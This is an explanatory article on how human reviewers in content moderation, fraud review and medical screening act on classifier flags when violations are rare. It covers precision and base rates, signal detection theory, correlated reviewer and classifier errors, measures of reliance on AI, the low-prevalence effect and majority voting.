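# How human reviewers use AI flags in content moderation and fraud review

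## What is an AI flag worth when violations are rare?

Social media platforms, banks and benefit agencies handle far too many posts, payments and claims for people to read each one, and only a small share break a rule or are fraudulent. Many of these organisations therefore run every item through a classifier, a program that has learned from past cases to estimate how likely an item is to be a violation. The classifier puts a flag, an automated mark for a possible violation or fraud, on the items it rates as suspicious, and human reviewers decide what to do with them. A target is an item that actually breaks a rule or is fraudulent.

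Psychologists and computer scientists have run many experiments on how people handle AI flags, mostly in medical screening and other tasks where people search images for something rare, and less often with moderators or fraud analysts. The same arithmetic applies in all these settings, and it starts from the base rate (also called prevalence), the share of items that are targets. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets in eight languages, all from a single day in September 2022. On average, 0.29% of the tweets were hateful. At rates like that, even if a classifier makes only a few mistakes per hundred harmless items, most of the items it flags will be harmless.

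### How a review queue works

*Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* (2020) describes how a large social network runs hundreds of classifiers, one for each group of policies, on every post, video and profile. Each classifier gives the item a score between 0 and 1. The organisation then picks a threshold and flags items that score above it.

Some systems use two thresholds. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes the usual practice, in which software removes posts above the upper threshold, leaves up posts below the lower one, and sends the rest to a queue for human review. The choice of thresholds depends on staffing as well as harm. According to figures cited in the paper, Facebook had 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in the second quarter of 2023, or four million posts a month per reviewer.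 *QUEST* (2021), a simulation study of moderation queues, also treats the thresholds as the main control over how a platform uses its review capacity.

A reviewer opens the flagged item and either upholds the flag, by removing the post or blocking the payment, or dismisses it. The decision may also become training data. In Lykouris and Weng's model, the classifier keeps learning from reviewers' verdicts, but posts that nobody reviews get no label, so it learns nothing from a violation that never enters the queue. The model assumes that a reviewer who looks at a post always finds out whether it is harmful. This assumption is useful for designing queues, but real reviewers make mistakes. If a reviewer dismisses a correct flag, the classifier learns from a harmful post labeled as harmless.

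In a flag-only queue, every item carries a flag, while a mixed queue also holds items without one. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) describes two uses of a classifier that lead to different queues. When a platform screens all new content, the classifier lets reviewers skip whatever it rates as safely harmless, so their queue is close to flag-only. When users have reported the content, the classifier takes out only the clearest violations, and reviewers get the rest whether or not a classifier would have flagged it. Mixed queues also arise from quality checks. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024), which is about using large language models as additional raters, includes a design in which the model and a person both rate the same items.

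In a flag-only queue, a reviewer can err by upholding a false flag or dismissing a correct one. In a mixed queue, the reviewer can also overlook a violation that the classifier missed. Acting on a flag is called compliance, and treating an item as harmless because it has no flag is called reliance. People can do a lot of one and little of the other.

### Precision, and a worked example

A yes-or-no judgement about an item, by a person or a program, has four possible outcomes. Marking a target is a hit, and failing to mark one is a miss. Marking a harmless item is a false alarm, and leaving it unmarked is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of targets marked, so the miss rate is one minus the hit rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items marked.

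Precision, known in medical papers as positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct. It is easy to confuse with the hit rate, which divides the number of correct flags by the number of targets instead of the number of flags.

Suppose 100,000 items arrive and 500 of them are targets, a base rate of 0.5%. The classifier has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, so it correctly flags 450 targets and wrongly flags 4,975 of the 99,500 harmless items. Of the 5,425 flags, 450 are correct, which is a precision of 8.3%. The 94,575 items without a flag include the other 50 targets.

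Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer for any numbers. With base rate π, hit rate H and false-alarm rate F,

precision = πH / (πH + (1 − π)F).

The rule is easier to use with odds. Before the classifier runs, the odds that an item is a target are 500 to 99,500, or 1 to 199. A flag multiplies those odds by H/F, here 0.90/0.05 = 18. The odds become 18 to 199, which is again a probability of 8.3%. The flag is good evidence because it makes the item more than sixteen times as likely to be a target, but about eleven out of twelve flagged items are still not targets.

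*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-known medical example, breast cancer screening, to illustrate the effect of low base rates. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, and mammograms detect 80% of cancers but also flag 10% of women without cancer, only about 7% of women with a positive result have cancer. Even physicians often give a far higher figure.

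Precision depends on the base rate, so it does not carry over from one stream of items to another. On a test set in which half the items are targets, the classifier in the example would have a precision of 95%. At the example's original base rate, reducing false alarms would improve precision more than catching more targets. If the classifier caught all 500 targets and nothing else changed, precision would rise only to 9.1%. Halving the false-alarm rate to 2.5% would raise it to 15%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.5%.

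The example is invented, but it doesn't make classifiers look worse than they are. Tonneau and colleagues tested widely used open models and a commercial one, Perspective API, on their representative tweets and kept the best for each language. No threshold gave both high precision and a high hit rate. About half of the hateful tweets did score in the top 3.2%. With a base rate of 0.29%, this implies that flagging everything in that top slice would have a precision of roughly 4.5% and would miss the other half of the hateful tweets. These figures are averages over languages, for text from one day on one platform, and precision was even lower for some languages outside Europe.

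An average also hides differences among flags. A score just over the threshold and a score near 1 both produce a flag, so a reviewer who sees only the flag cannot tell how strong the evidence is. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) describes a pipeline that ran 97 classifiers on each Reddit comment and sent the comment to human annotators if at least 80 classifiers agreed that it broke a norm. The annotators found violations in 9.5% of comments in the lowest band of agreement, 12% in the middle band and 28% in the highest.

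The annotators found violations in 1% of comments below the line. The study describes this as a low false-negative rate, but 1% of a very large number of comments can still be many violations. If 95 of every 100 comments fell below the line, they would contain about one violation, while the five above it would contain at most 1.4, even if all five came from the top band, where the rate was 28%. In the worked example, only 0.05% of unflagged items are targets, or about one in 1,900, but they make up a tenth of all targets.

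In a flag-only queue, the 8.3% is also the base rate, because every item the reviewer sees has a flag. The classifier has turned a stream with one target in 200 items into a queue with one in twelve. That rate already includes the evidence from the flag, so a reviewer who knows the rate and then leans towards "target" because an item is flagged counts the flag twice.

In a queue that mixes flagged and unflagged items, the flag still indicates which items are more likely to be targets. If the organisation added 5,425 randomly chosen unflagged items to the 5,425 flagged ones, the base rate in the queue would drop to about 4.2%, but 8.3% of the flagged items would still be targets, compared with 0.05% of the unflagged ones.

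### What the reviewer's own judgement adds

Now suppose that a reviewer reads each item without regard to the flag and finds 85% of targets and 10% of harmless items suspect. Suppose too that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the classifier's, so the reviewer is equally likely to misjudge a harmless item whether or not it is flagged, and the same goes for targets.

On average, the reviewer finds 382.5 of the 450 flagged targets and 497.5 of the 4,975 falsely flagged items suspect. The probability that a flagged item is a target is therefore 382.5/880, or about 43%, if it also looks suspect to the reviewer, and 67.5/4,545, or about 1.5%, if it looks harmless. The table also shows what the results for unflagged items would be if someone reviewed them all.

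| Classifier | Reviewer finds the item | Expected items | Expected targets | Chance of a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | suspect | 880 | 382.5 | 43% |
| Flag | harmless | 4,545 | 67.5 | 1.5% |
| No flag | suspect | 9,495 | 42.5 | 0.45% |
| No flag | harmless | 85,080 | 7.5 | 0.009% |

Flagged items that the reviewer upholds are therefore much more likely to be violations than flagged items in general, but they are still more likely harmless than not. The results also depend on how the organisation combines the two verdicts. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* distinguishes an AND rule, which counts a case as positive only if both tests are positive, from an OR rule, which requires only one. A flag-only queue follows the AND rule, because an item is removed only if the classifier flags it and the reviewer upholds the flag. With these numbers, the whole system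 catches 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of violations and wrongly acts on 0.5% of harmless items. The human check cuts false alarms to a tenth of what the classifier alone would produce, but it can only lower the share of violations caught.

Hit and false-alarm rates both depend on how well a reviewer can tell targets from harmless items and on how readily the reviewer says "target". Signal detection theory separates these two factors. It assumes that each item gives the reviewer some amount of evidence, that targets give more on average, and that the amounts for targets and harmless items form two overlapping bell curves. Discriminability, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two peaks in units of their standard deviation. It equals z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. In the example, d′ is about 2.3 for the reviewer and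 2.9 for the classifier.

The criterion is how much evidence a reviewer requires before calling an item a target. A stricter criterion gives fewer false alarms but more misses. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, stress that the criterion is largely under the observer's control, whereas d′ depends on factors such as image quality and the observer's skill and attention. On the usual scale, a criterion of 0 is midway between the two peaks, and positive values are strict. The reviewer's 85% hit rate and 10% false-alarm rate correspond to a criterion of 0.12, which is close to neutral.

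In this queue, the reviewer judges 89.6% of items correctly. Dismissing every flag without reading anything would be correct 91.7% of the time, so the reviewer's approach is a poor choice if the goal is to be right as often as possible.

Maniscalco and colleagues show that the criterion that maximises accuracy is the natural logarithm of the odds against a target, divided by d′. With equal numbers of targets and harmless items, the logarithm is 0 and the neutral criterion is best. In the flag-only queue, the odds against a target are about 11 to 1, so the best criterion is 1.04. A reviewer of the same skill who adopted it would be right 95% of the time and would wrongly uphold only 1.4% of false flags, but would catch 55% of the flagged targets instead of 85%. People miss a larger share of targets as targets become rarer, which experimenters call the low-prevalence effect. Someone simply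 trying to be accurate should show some increase in misses.

### When to uphold a flag

Few organisations would accept missing 45% of flagged targets in exchange for higher accuracy. Accuracy gives equal weight to missed violations and false alarms, but leaving up a death threat and taking down a joke are not equally bad, nor are paying out on a stolen card and delaying an honest purchase.

Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, set out the general calculation. Give each of the four outcomes a value, multiply it by how often that outcome occurs at a given criterion, and add the results. The best criterion is the one with the highest total. For a single item this comes down to a short rule. If p is the probability that the item is a target, the reviewer should uphold the flag when

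p × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm).

The harm of a miss is how much worse it is to let a target through than to catch it, and the harm of a false alarm is how much worse it is to act against a harmless item than to leave it alone. The threshold for acting depends only on the ratio of the two. If they are equal, p, the probability that the item is a target, must exceed 50%. If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, p need only exceed one in eleven, or 9.1%.

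In the example, a reviewer who considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad should dismiss every flag, because even a flagged item that looks suspect has only a 43% chance of being a violation, which is below the 50% needed to uphold the flag. Upholding flags on suspect-looking items becomes worthwhile when a miss is about 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm, and upholding flags on harmless-looking items when a miss is more than 66 times as bad. Between these two ratios, the right decision depends on how the item looks, so reading it is worth the time. Below 1.3, the reviewer should dismiss every flag and the organisation could switch the classifier off, while above 66 the reviewer should uphold every flag and the organisation could let the classifier decide.

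A reviewer who cannot look at the item, perhaps for lack of time, should uphold a flag only if a miss is more than 11 times as bad as a false alarm. If an item looks suspect but has no flag, the reviewer should act on it only if a miss is more than 222 times as bad. Acting on these unflagged items would therefore be a mistake in most queues, even though they include 42.5 of the 50 targets that the classifier missed.

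Costs move the criterion in the same way as the base rate does. The formula of Maniscalco and colleagues adds the logarithm of the cost ratio (false alarm over miss) to the logarithm of the odds, then divides by d′. If a miss is ten times as costly as a false alarm, the best criterion in the flag-only queue falls from 1.04 to 0.04. Solving the formula for the cost ratio shows that the reviewer who catches 85% of targets at a false-alarm rate of 10% behaves as if a miss were about eight times as costly as a false alarm. Whether that reviewer is too lenient or too strict depends on what the organisation thinks the ratio is, and reviewers who have never been given a figure will each use their own.

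### When reviewer and classifier make the same mistakes

The 43% figure assumes, generously, that the reviewer and the classifier err independently. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* calls this assumption reasonable for two medical tests only if they detect different biological signs, as when one looks for a visible lesion and the other is a genetic assay. A moderator who reads the same words as the classifier hardly meets that condition, though a fraud analyst who phones the account holder comes closer.

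Tonneau and colleagues examined their classifiers' errors. Among the highest-scoring tweets, the main source of error was offensive language that did not attack a protected group, which made up 38% of the top 0.5%. The classifiers also wrongly flagged tweets that quoted hateful language without endorsing it and tweets whose meaning depended on context. Human annotators agreed only moderately about cases near the boundary between hate and non-hate. People probably misjudge many of the same tweets that classifiers do, although this is an inference from the kinds of error, not a measured overlap.

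If the classifier and reviewer err independently, the chance that both mark a harmless item is the product of their false-alarm rates, 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. If their errors tend to fall on the same items, the chance is higher than this product by an amount called the covariance. The same correction applies to the chance that both mark a violation, which under independence is the product of their detection rates. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test*, which gives these formulas for pairs of medical tests, represents moderate dependence by setting each covariance halfway between zero and its largest possible value.

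In the moderation example, that means adding 0.0225 for harmless items, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34, and 0.0425 for targets. The reviewer still finds 85% of all targets and 10% of all harmless items suspect. But among falsely flagged items, the share the reviewer finds suspect rises from 10% to 55%, because the classifier has flagged items that the reviewer also finds hard. The queue now contains 404 targets and 2,736 harmless items that are both flagged and suspect, so the chance that such an item is a target falls from 43% to 13%. Upholding the flag is worthwhile only if a miss is nearly seven times as bad as a false alarm, compared with 1.3 times before.

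Almost all of the damage comes from correlated errors on harmless items. If errors were correlated only on those items and independent on targets, the figure would still be about 12%. When targets are rare, even a mild tendency for the person and the program to raise the same false alarms produces enough of them to outnumber the true cases.

The reviewer also does worse on unflagged items. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests are positively dependent, the second test's hit rate rises among cases that the first test marked and falls among cases that it did not. With the covariance above, the reviewer would catch 90% of the flagged targets but only about 43% of those that the classifier missed. A hit rate measured on flagged items would therefore be a poor guide to how well the same reviewer would catch the classifier's misses in a mixed queue.

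Theoretical work on people and AI reaches the same conclusion. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) divides the disagreements into an "opportunity", the items on which the person is right and the AI wrong, and a "risk", the items on which the AI is right and the person wrong. Among the flagged items in the example, the opportunity is 4,478 items and the risk is 68 if the person's and the AI's errors are independent. If the errors are correlated, the opportunity halves to 2,239 and the risk falls to 46. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, find that when the AI's errors are negatively correlated with the person's, so that each tends to be right where the other is wrong, the decision-maker has strategies that are guaranteed to do better on average, even without knowing exactly how good each source is.

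According to *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a flag cannot make a perfect reasoner's decisions worse. If she knew how far the AI's information overlapped with her own, she would discount the overlap and use the rest, so at worst the flag would add nothing. But a flag can mislead a reviewer who treats it as an independent second opinion. If a flagged item also looked suspect to her, she would put the chance of a violation at 43% when it is actually 13%. If her organisation's costs set the threshold for upholding a flag at, say, 25%, she would uphold thousands of flags that she should dismiss.

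### Why "follow the AI when it is right" cannot be a rule

People who work with AI are often advised to follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, and many experiments measure people against this standard. Von Felten and colleagues define appropriate reliance this way. They record each participant's judgement before and after the AI's advice, then measure how often participants who were initially wrong switched when the AI was right, and how often those who were initially right kept their answer when the AI was wrong. The ideal score on both measures is 1. Over-reliance here means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means failing to follow it when it is right.

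Suppose the careful reviewer from the example makes errors independently of the AI's, and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. She finds 4,545 of the flagged items harmless and dismisses them all. This is the right decision under that weighting, because only 1.5% of these items are violations, well below the 9.1% needed to justify upholding a flag. The AI was wrong about roughly 4,477 of them, so she gets a perfect score for rejecting wrong flags. It was right about the other 67 or so, and she scores 0 for accepting correct flags that she first disagreed with. She could raise that score only by upholding flags on items that look harmless to her, which would mean 66 wrongful removals for each violation caught.

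A reviewer cannot follow the maxim when she makes her decision, because it depends on whether the AI is right about the item, and that is what she is trying to work out. People can use it only to grade decisions afterwards, once somebody knows the truth.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose a definition that avoids the problem. They imagine a decision-maker who must choose between two recommendations, one from the AI and one from a person who has already judged the item alone. That person may be the decision-maker at an earlier moment. The reliance level is the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when the two differ, because when they agree, nobody can tell which one the decision-maker followed. The appropriate level is the one a rational decision-maker would show if they knew all the relevant probabilities and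 how bad each possible outcome would be, but not the truth about the individual item. Over-reliance is any level above that, and under-reliance is any level below it.

By this definition, the right amount of reliance depends on the queue, even when the reviewer's skill and the classifier's stay the same. In the flag-only queue, at a cost ratio of ten, the appropriate level is 0, because the only disagreements are over flagged items that look harmless to the reviewer, and she should trust her own judgment on all of them. If the same reviewer saw all 100,000 items, she would also disagree with the classifier on 9,495 unflagged items that looked suspect to her, and on those she should side with the classifier. She would then follow the classifier in 9,495 of 14,040 disagreements, a reliance level of 68%.

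However, a reviewer can follow the AI the right share of the time and still do worse than the AI alone. Suppose each wrongful removal counts as 1 point of loss and each miss as 10. Over 100,000 items, the total loss is 5,475 if the classifier decides everything and 10,700 if the reviewer decides alone. Guo and colleagues call the better of these two results the rational baseline. The rational benchmark is the result of choosing the right recommendation for each kind of disagreement. Here that means following the AI in 68% of disagreements, and the loss is only 1,672.5. A reviewer who also follows the AI in 68% of disagreements, but picks them at random, has a perfect reliance level and a loss of about 7,170, which is more than if she had let the classifier decide everything.

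Guo and colleagues distinguish two ways a decision-maker can fall short. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong items. The random reviewer has only discrimination loss.

Applying this split to data from earlier experiments changed the interpretation of their results. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, online participants answered multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Some participants also saw explanations of the AI's answers. The explanations did not improve results overall, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that they had made people rely on the AI too much. In the reanalysis, people did follow the AI somewhat too often, but this hurt their results very little. Accepting its advice on the wrong questions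 hurt them much more.

Another reanalysed experiment, by Lai and Tan, is closer to fraud review because participants had to tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from considering their judgments as well. Telling participants how accurate the AI was reduced discrimination loss more than showing them a heatmap of the words behind its prediction.

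None of these experiments studied rare targets, so the size of the losses may not carry over to a queue in which eleven out of twelve flags are false. The framework also has the decision-maker choose between two recommendations, which assumes that there is nothing left to decide when the person and the AI agree. That assumption fails in such a queue. If false alarms and misses are equally bad, the reviewer should let go the 880 items that both the reviewer and the classifier mark as suspect.

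## How does rarity alone change what reviewers catch?

Even without AI, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so a reviewer's hit rate depends partly on the queue. Most experiments on this low-prevalence effect compare a low base rate with one of 50%.

### Rare targets in the laboratory

*Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) drew attention to the effect with an experiment that imitated airport baggage screening. Volunteers looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

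Some misses of this kind happen because people press the wrong key. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff ran a similar search with twenty young adults, who could look at each image for as long as they liked and knew before each block whether tools would be common or rare. Ten of them could answer only once. They missed 10% of the tools at a base rate of 50%, 19% at 10% and 31% at 2%. The other ten could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and they missed 4%, 10% and 10%. After many images without a tool, people had got into the habit of pressing the "absent" key, and sometimes realised just too late that they had seen one. With only ten people in each group, though, the study could have failed to detect a smaller effect of rarity that remained after corrections.

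Habit seems to explain less in harder searches. In 2007 Wolfe's group used X-ray images of luggage to test seven ways of helping people find more of the rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that they made people answer more slowly, had two people search together and mixed common targets in with the rare ones, among other changes. The only change that helped was inserting short bursts of images with common targets and feedback between longer runs with rare targets and no feedback. It also raised false alarms. Fleck and Mitroff objected that people who had to slow down may just have started searching later, so the failure of that change doesn't fully rule out haste as a cause of misses. *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence* (Kunar, Rich and Wolfe, 2010) puts typical miss rates at 30–40%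 for targets that appear in 1–2% of images.

How often each kind of target appears also seems to affect how reliably people spot it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer could therefore catch most common violations in a queue and still miss most of an unusual kind.

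### Radiologists in their normal workflow

Volunteers in a laboratory have little reason to worry about missing a tool. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists at work. Over nine months they added 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the routine screening workload of a hospital practice. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an added case. The additions raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, where half the cases showed cancer.

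Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, all six laboratory readers found seven, and each of the other eight was found by at least one reader. The false-alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance.

The two settings differed in more than the base rate. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, which would have narrowed the difference between the settings. But the clinic may also have had more interruptions and time pressure, which would have widened it. A cleaner test would be hard to run, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer, and nobody could get them to read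 thousands of normal mammograms in a laboratory. The mammograms also carried marks from computer-aided detection software, so the readers had some help.

Wolfe (2016) suggests in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* that rarity might account for half of the cancers that screening misses, but this is an extrapolation from one experiment with fairly subtle cancers.

An earlier laboratory study of radiologists, by Gur and colleagues in 2003, found no effect of the base rate on accuracy. It measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which reflects how well ratings separate targets from harmless cases, regardless of where people draw the line between them. When Gur's team reanalysed the data in 2008, they found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had shifted with the base rate in the way a stricter criterion would produce. Rarity also raised the miss rates of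 specialists who check cervical smears. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) reports the same effect in new baggage screeners.

### A stricter criterion or a shorter search

Someone searching an image has to decide whether what they see is a target and whether to keep looking. Wolfe and Van Wert proposed in 2010 that when targets are rare, people adopt a stricter criterion for calling something a target and give up sooner when they have found nothing. A radiologist may therefore miss a small tumour either by looking straight at it and judging it harmless or by ending the search before looking at it.

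Wolfe and Van Wert tested whether haste could explain the misses by making targets very common. Their abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010), describes a simulated baggage search with targets present 98% of the time. If people missed rare targets only because they rushed the more frequent answer, they should have rushed their "present" answers when targets were common. They did not speed up, but they made more false alarms, as people would if they needed less evidence to answer "present".

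Rarity also appears to shift the criterion in tasks where there is no search to cut short. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025), people saw one white blood cell at a time for two seconds and judged whether it was a blast cell, an abnormal cell that is often a sign of leukaemia. Those who got feedback became stricter about calling something a blast cell when the share of blast cells fell from 50% to 20%.

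The evidence for early quitting comes from eye tracking. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. People also quit sooner when they usually find targets quickly. In *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, researchers tracked people's eye movements and secretly added a target at a chosen time during the search. When targets appeared after two seconds instead of four, people inspected fewer items before giving up on images without a target.

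It is hard to tell from hit and false-alarm rates alone which mechanism is at work. People who quit early answer "absent" without having seen everything, which lowers both hits and false alarms, much as a strict criterion does. Hasty key presses have the same effect. The corrections in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment showed that many of the misses were hasty key presses, yet the average rates look like a pure criterion shift. The d′ calculated from them is 3.7 at all three base rates, while the criterion rises from 0.6 to 1.0 to 1.4.

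The mammogram experiment weakly suggests that strictness was not the only cause there either. If rarity had only made the radiologists stricter, the change that raised misses from 12% to 30% should have cut the false-alarm rate from 27% to about 10%, but it fell only to 20%. If they had instead read as they did in the laboratory but, in one case out of five, stopped before reaching anything suspicious, they would have missed 30% of the cancers and had a false-alarm rate of 22%, which is closer to what happened. Fifty harmless cases are too few to be sure, and interruptions in the clinic could have had the same effect as stopping early.

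### When a strict criterion is a mistake

Evans and colleagues point out that it is usually wise to be slow to report rare events, because someone who thinks they have seen, for example, a flying saucer is probably wrong.

But a strict criterion also lets more targets through. In the flag-only queue of the worked example, a reviewer who adopts the criterion that maximises accuracy avoids about 428 wrongful removals but misses another 136 violations. This trade is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about three times as bad as a false alarm.

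Maximising accuracy would be a bad goal for cancer screening. At a base rate of 1%, a radiologist as skilled as those in the mammogram experiment would catch fewer than 5% of cancers if they aimed only to be right as often as possible. The radiologists in the clinic caught 70%. By the same formulas, their answers are very roughly consistent with treating a missed cancer as 80 times as bad as a needless follow-up. If a missed cancer is worse than that, they were too reluctant to order follow-ups, even though they adjusted to rarity far less than they would have if they were maximising accuracy.

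Reviewers can also assume the wrong base rate for a queue. A reviewer might know that one post in 200 breaks the rules but not realise that the classifier has raised the rate in the queue to one in twelve. If this reviewer aimed for accuracy using the one-in-200 rate, they would catch 13% of the flagged targets instead of 55%. Lyu and colleagues describe a similar situation in large hospitals, where an automated analyser screens samples first. Technologists then see a set of cells enriched with abnormal ones, while knowing that abnormal cells are rarer in the original samples.

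### When people widen the category instead

Rarity can also make people more likely to call an item a target. Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people coloured dots and asked whether each was blue. As blue dots became rare, people who got no feedback began to call more of the purplish ones blue. When threatening faces became rare, people saw more neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they judged more of the ambiguous ones unethical. In a review queue, this effect, called prevalence-induced concept change, would cause more false alarms on borderline items, whereas the low-prevalence effect would cause more misses.

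Much of the difference seems to come from feedback. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, each comparing a base rate of 1–30% with one of 40–60%. At the low base rate, people needed more evidence before they reported a target. The shift was very large, at 1.80 standard deviations (Hedges' g, which corrects for small samples; 95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). The difference in d′, which measures how well people distinguish targets from non-targets, was 0.13, and its confidence interval included zero.

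The criterion shift was 0.97 larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right than when they got no feedback, though the size of that difference is quite uncertain (interval 0.08 to 1.86). The shift also grew by about 0.05 for each percentage point of difference between the two base rates. Neither expertise nor time limits made a reliable difference.

These figures may well overstate what happens at work. Small studies reported bigger shifts than large ones, a pattern that publication bias can produce, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons had usable data. Caruso and colleagues caution that laboratories often give feedback after every item, while many workplaces give little or none.

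Lyu and colleagues discuss one possible explanation for the role of feedback: people try to balance their two kinds of error. The reviewer in the worked example catches 85% of targets and wrongly marks 10% of harmless items. If 50 of 100 items are targets, she makes 7.5 misses and 5 false alarms on average. If only 20 are targets, the same criterion gives 3 misses and 8 false alarms. Feedback shows her that most of her mistakes are now false alarms, so she starts to require stronger evidence before marking an item. Without feedback, she notices only that she keeps answering "harmless", and she may start to wonder whether she is missing targets.

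The blast-cell study tested this with 25 novices and 21 experts, most of them medical technologists. None of them knew in advance how common blast cells would be. Each person judged 360 cells with feedback and 360 without, in random order. In each set, blast cells made up 50% of the first 120 cells and 20% of the rest. In the table, a higher criterion is stricter. The last column gives the average tightening with feedback, divided by its standard deviation across people. It comes from the study's t statistics and is not on the same scale as the pooled figure of 1.80.

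| Group | Criterion without feedback, 50% blasts | Criterion without feedback, 20% blasts | Tightening with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, no-feedback set first | 0.04 | −0.09 | 2.4 |
| Novices, feedback set first | 0.89 | 0.91 | 1.9 |
| Experts, no-feedback set first | 0.37 | 0.31 | 1.1 |
| Experts, feedback set first | 0.55 | 0.51 | 1.0 |

With feedback, both groups became stricter about calling a cell a blast as blasts became rare, though the experts changed less than the novices. Without feedback, neither group's criterion changed reliably. The low-prevalence effect disappeared, but the slight shifts towards leniency were within the range of chance, so the study doesn't show that concept change replaced that effect.

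The novices who had feedback first kept their strict criterion throughout the next set, even though half of the cells were blasts again. Experts were somewhat strict even before any feedback. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the experts may have brought this strictness from their work, where abnormal cells are less common, though the researchers did not know the actual rate. Experience did not protect experts from the effect of feedback, which reliably shifted both those who reviewed more than 1,000 blood smears a year and those who reviewed fewer than 500.

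People can learn that targets are rare without feedback on each item. In an earlier blast-cell experiment, Trueblood and colleagues announced the base rate before each block and gave no feedback during the main task, yet both novices and experts became less willing to call a cell a blast cell when blast cells were rare. Their modelling suggested that novices mostly leaned towards the likelier answer before evaluating the image, while the base rate had more influence on how experts evaluated the image itself.

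Concept change therefore seems most likely when people have no feedback, do not know the base rate and are judging a category without a sharp boundary, such as "blue" or "unethical". The results are less consistent when there is a fairly clear right answer. In three studies, people judged without feedback whether two photographs showed the same person. Davis and colleagues found a shift towards leniency, Papesh and colleagues found a small one, and Weatherford and colleagues found none.

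### Why a majority vote may not help

Many organisations ask several people to label the same item and take the majority answer, hoping that individual mistakes cancel out. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can fail when targets are rare. Its Study 1 reanalyses Trueblood's data from students who had practised telling blast cells from other white blood cells. The students knew what share of the cells in each block were blast cells. When that share was 10%, individual students missed 51.1% of the blast cells on average.

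Suppose three such people judge a blast cell independently, and each recognises it with probability p. The majority gets it right if all three recognise it, which has probability p³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). With p = 0.489, the chance that the majority is right is

0.489³ + 3 × 0.489² × 0.511 = 0.117 + 0.367 = 0.484.

A majority vote of three people misses 51.6% of blast cells, slightly more than one person does, and a majority of seven would miss 52.4%. If each person missed 30%, a majority of three would miss 21.6%. Voting makes the more likely answer even more likely, so it helps when individuals are right more than half the time and hurts when they are right less often than that. When Epping and colleagues drew random sets of one, three, five and seven judgements from the real data, larger crowds missed fewer targets at most base rates but more at a 10%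 base rate.

Majority voting helps real voters less than the formula predicts, even when each voter is better than chance, because they tend to miss the same items. If a fifth of blast cells are hard and 90% of people miss each of those, while 15% miss each of the others, the average miss rate is again 30%. But a majority vote of three people now misses 24%, because the majority almost always gets the hard cells wrong.

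Misses that remain after the vote can end up in a classifier's training labels, and Epping and colleagues later tested remedies for this in a field experiment. The number of misses also depends on the voting rule. If one "blast" vote out of three were enough for a "blast" label, three independent people who each missed 51.1% would together miss only 13%, but they would also raise more false alarms.

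## Do reviewers follow flags less when flags are often wrong?

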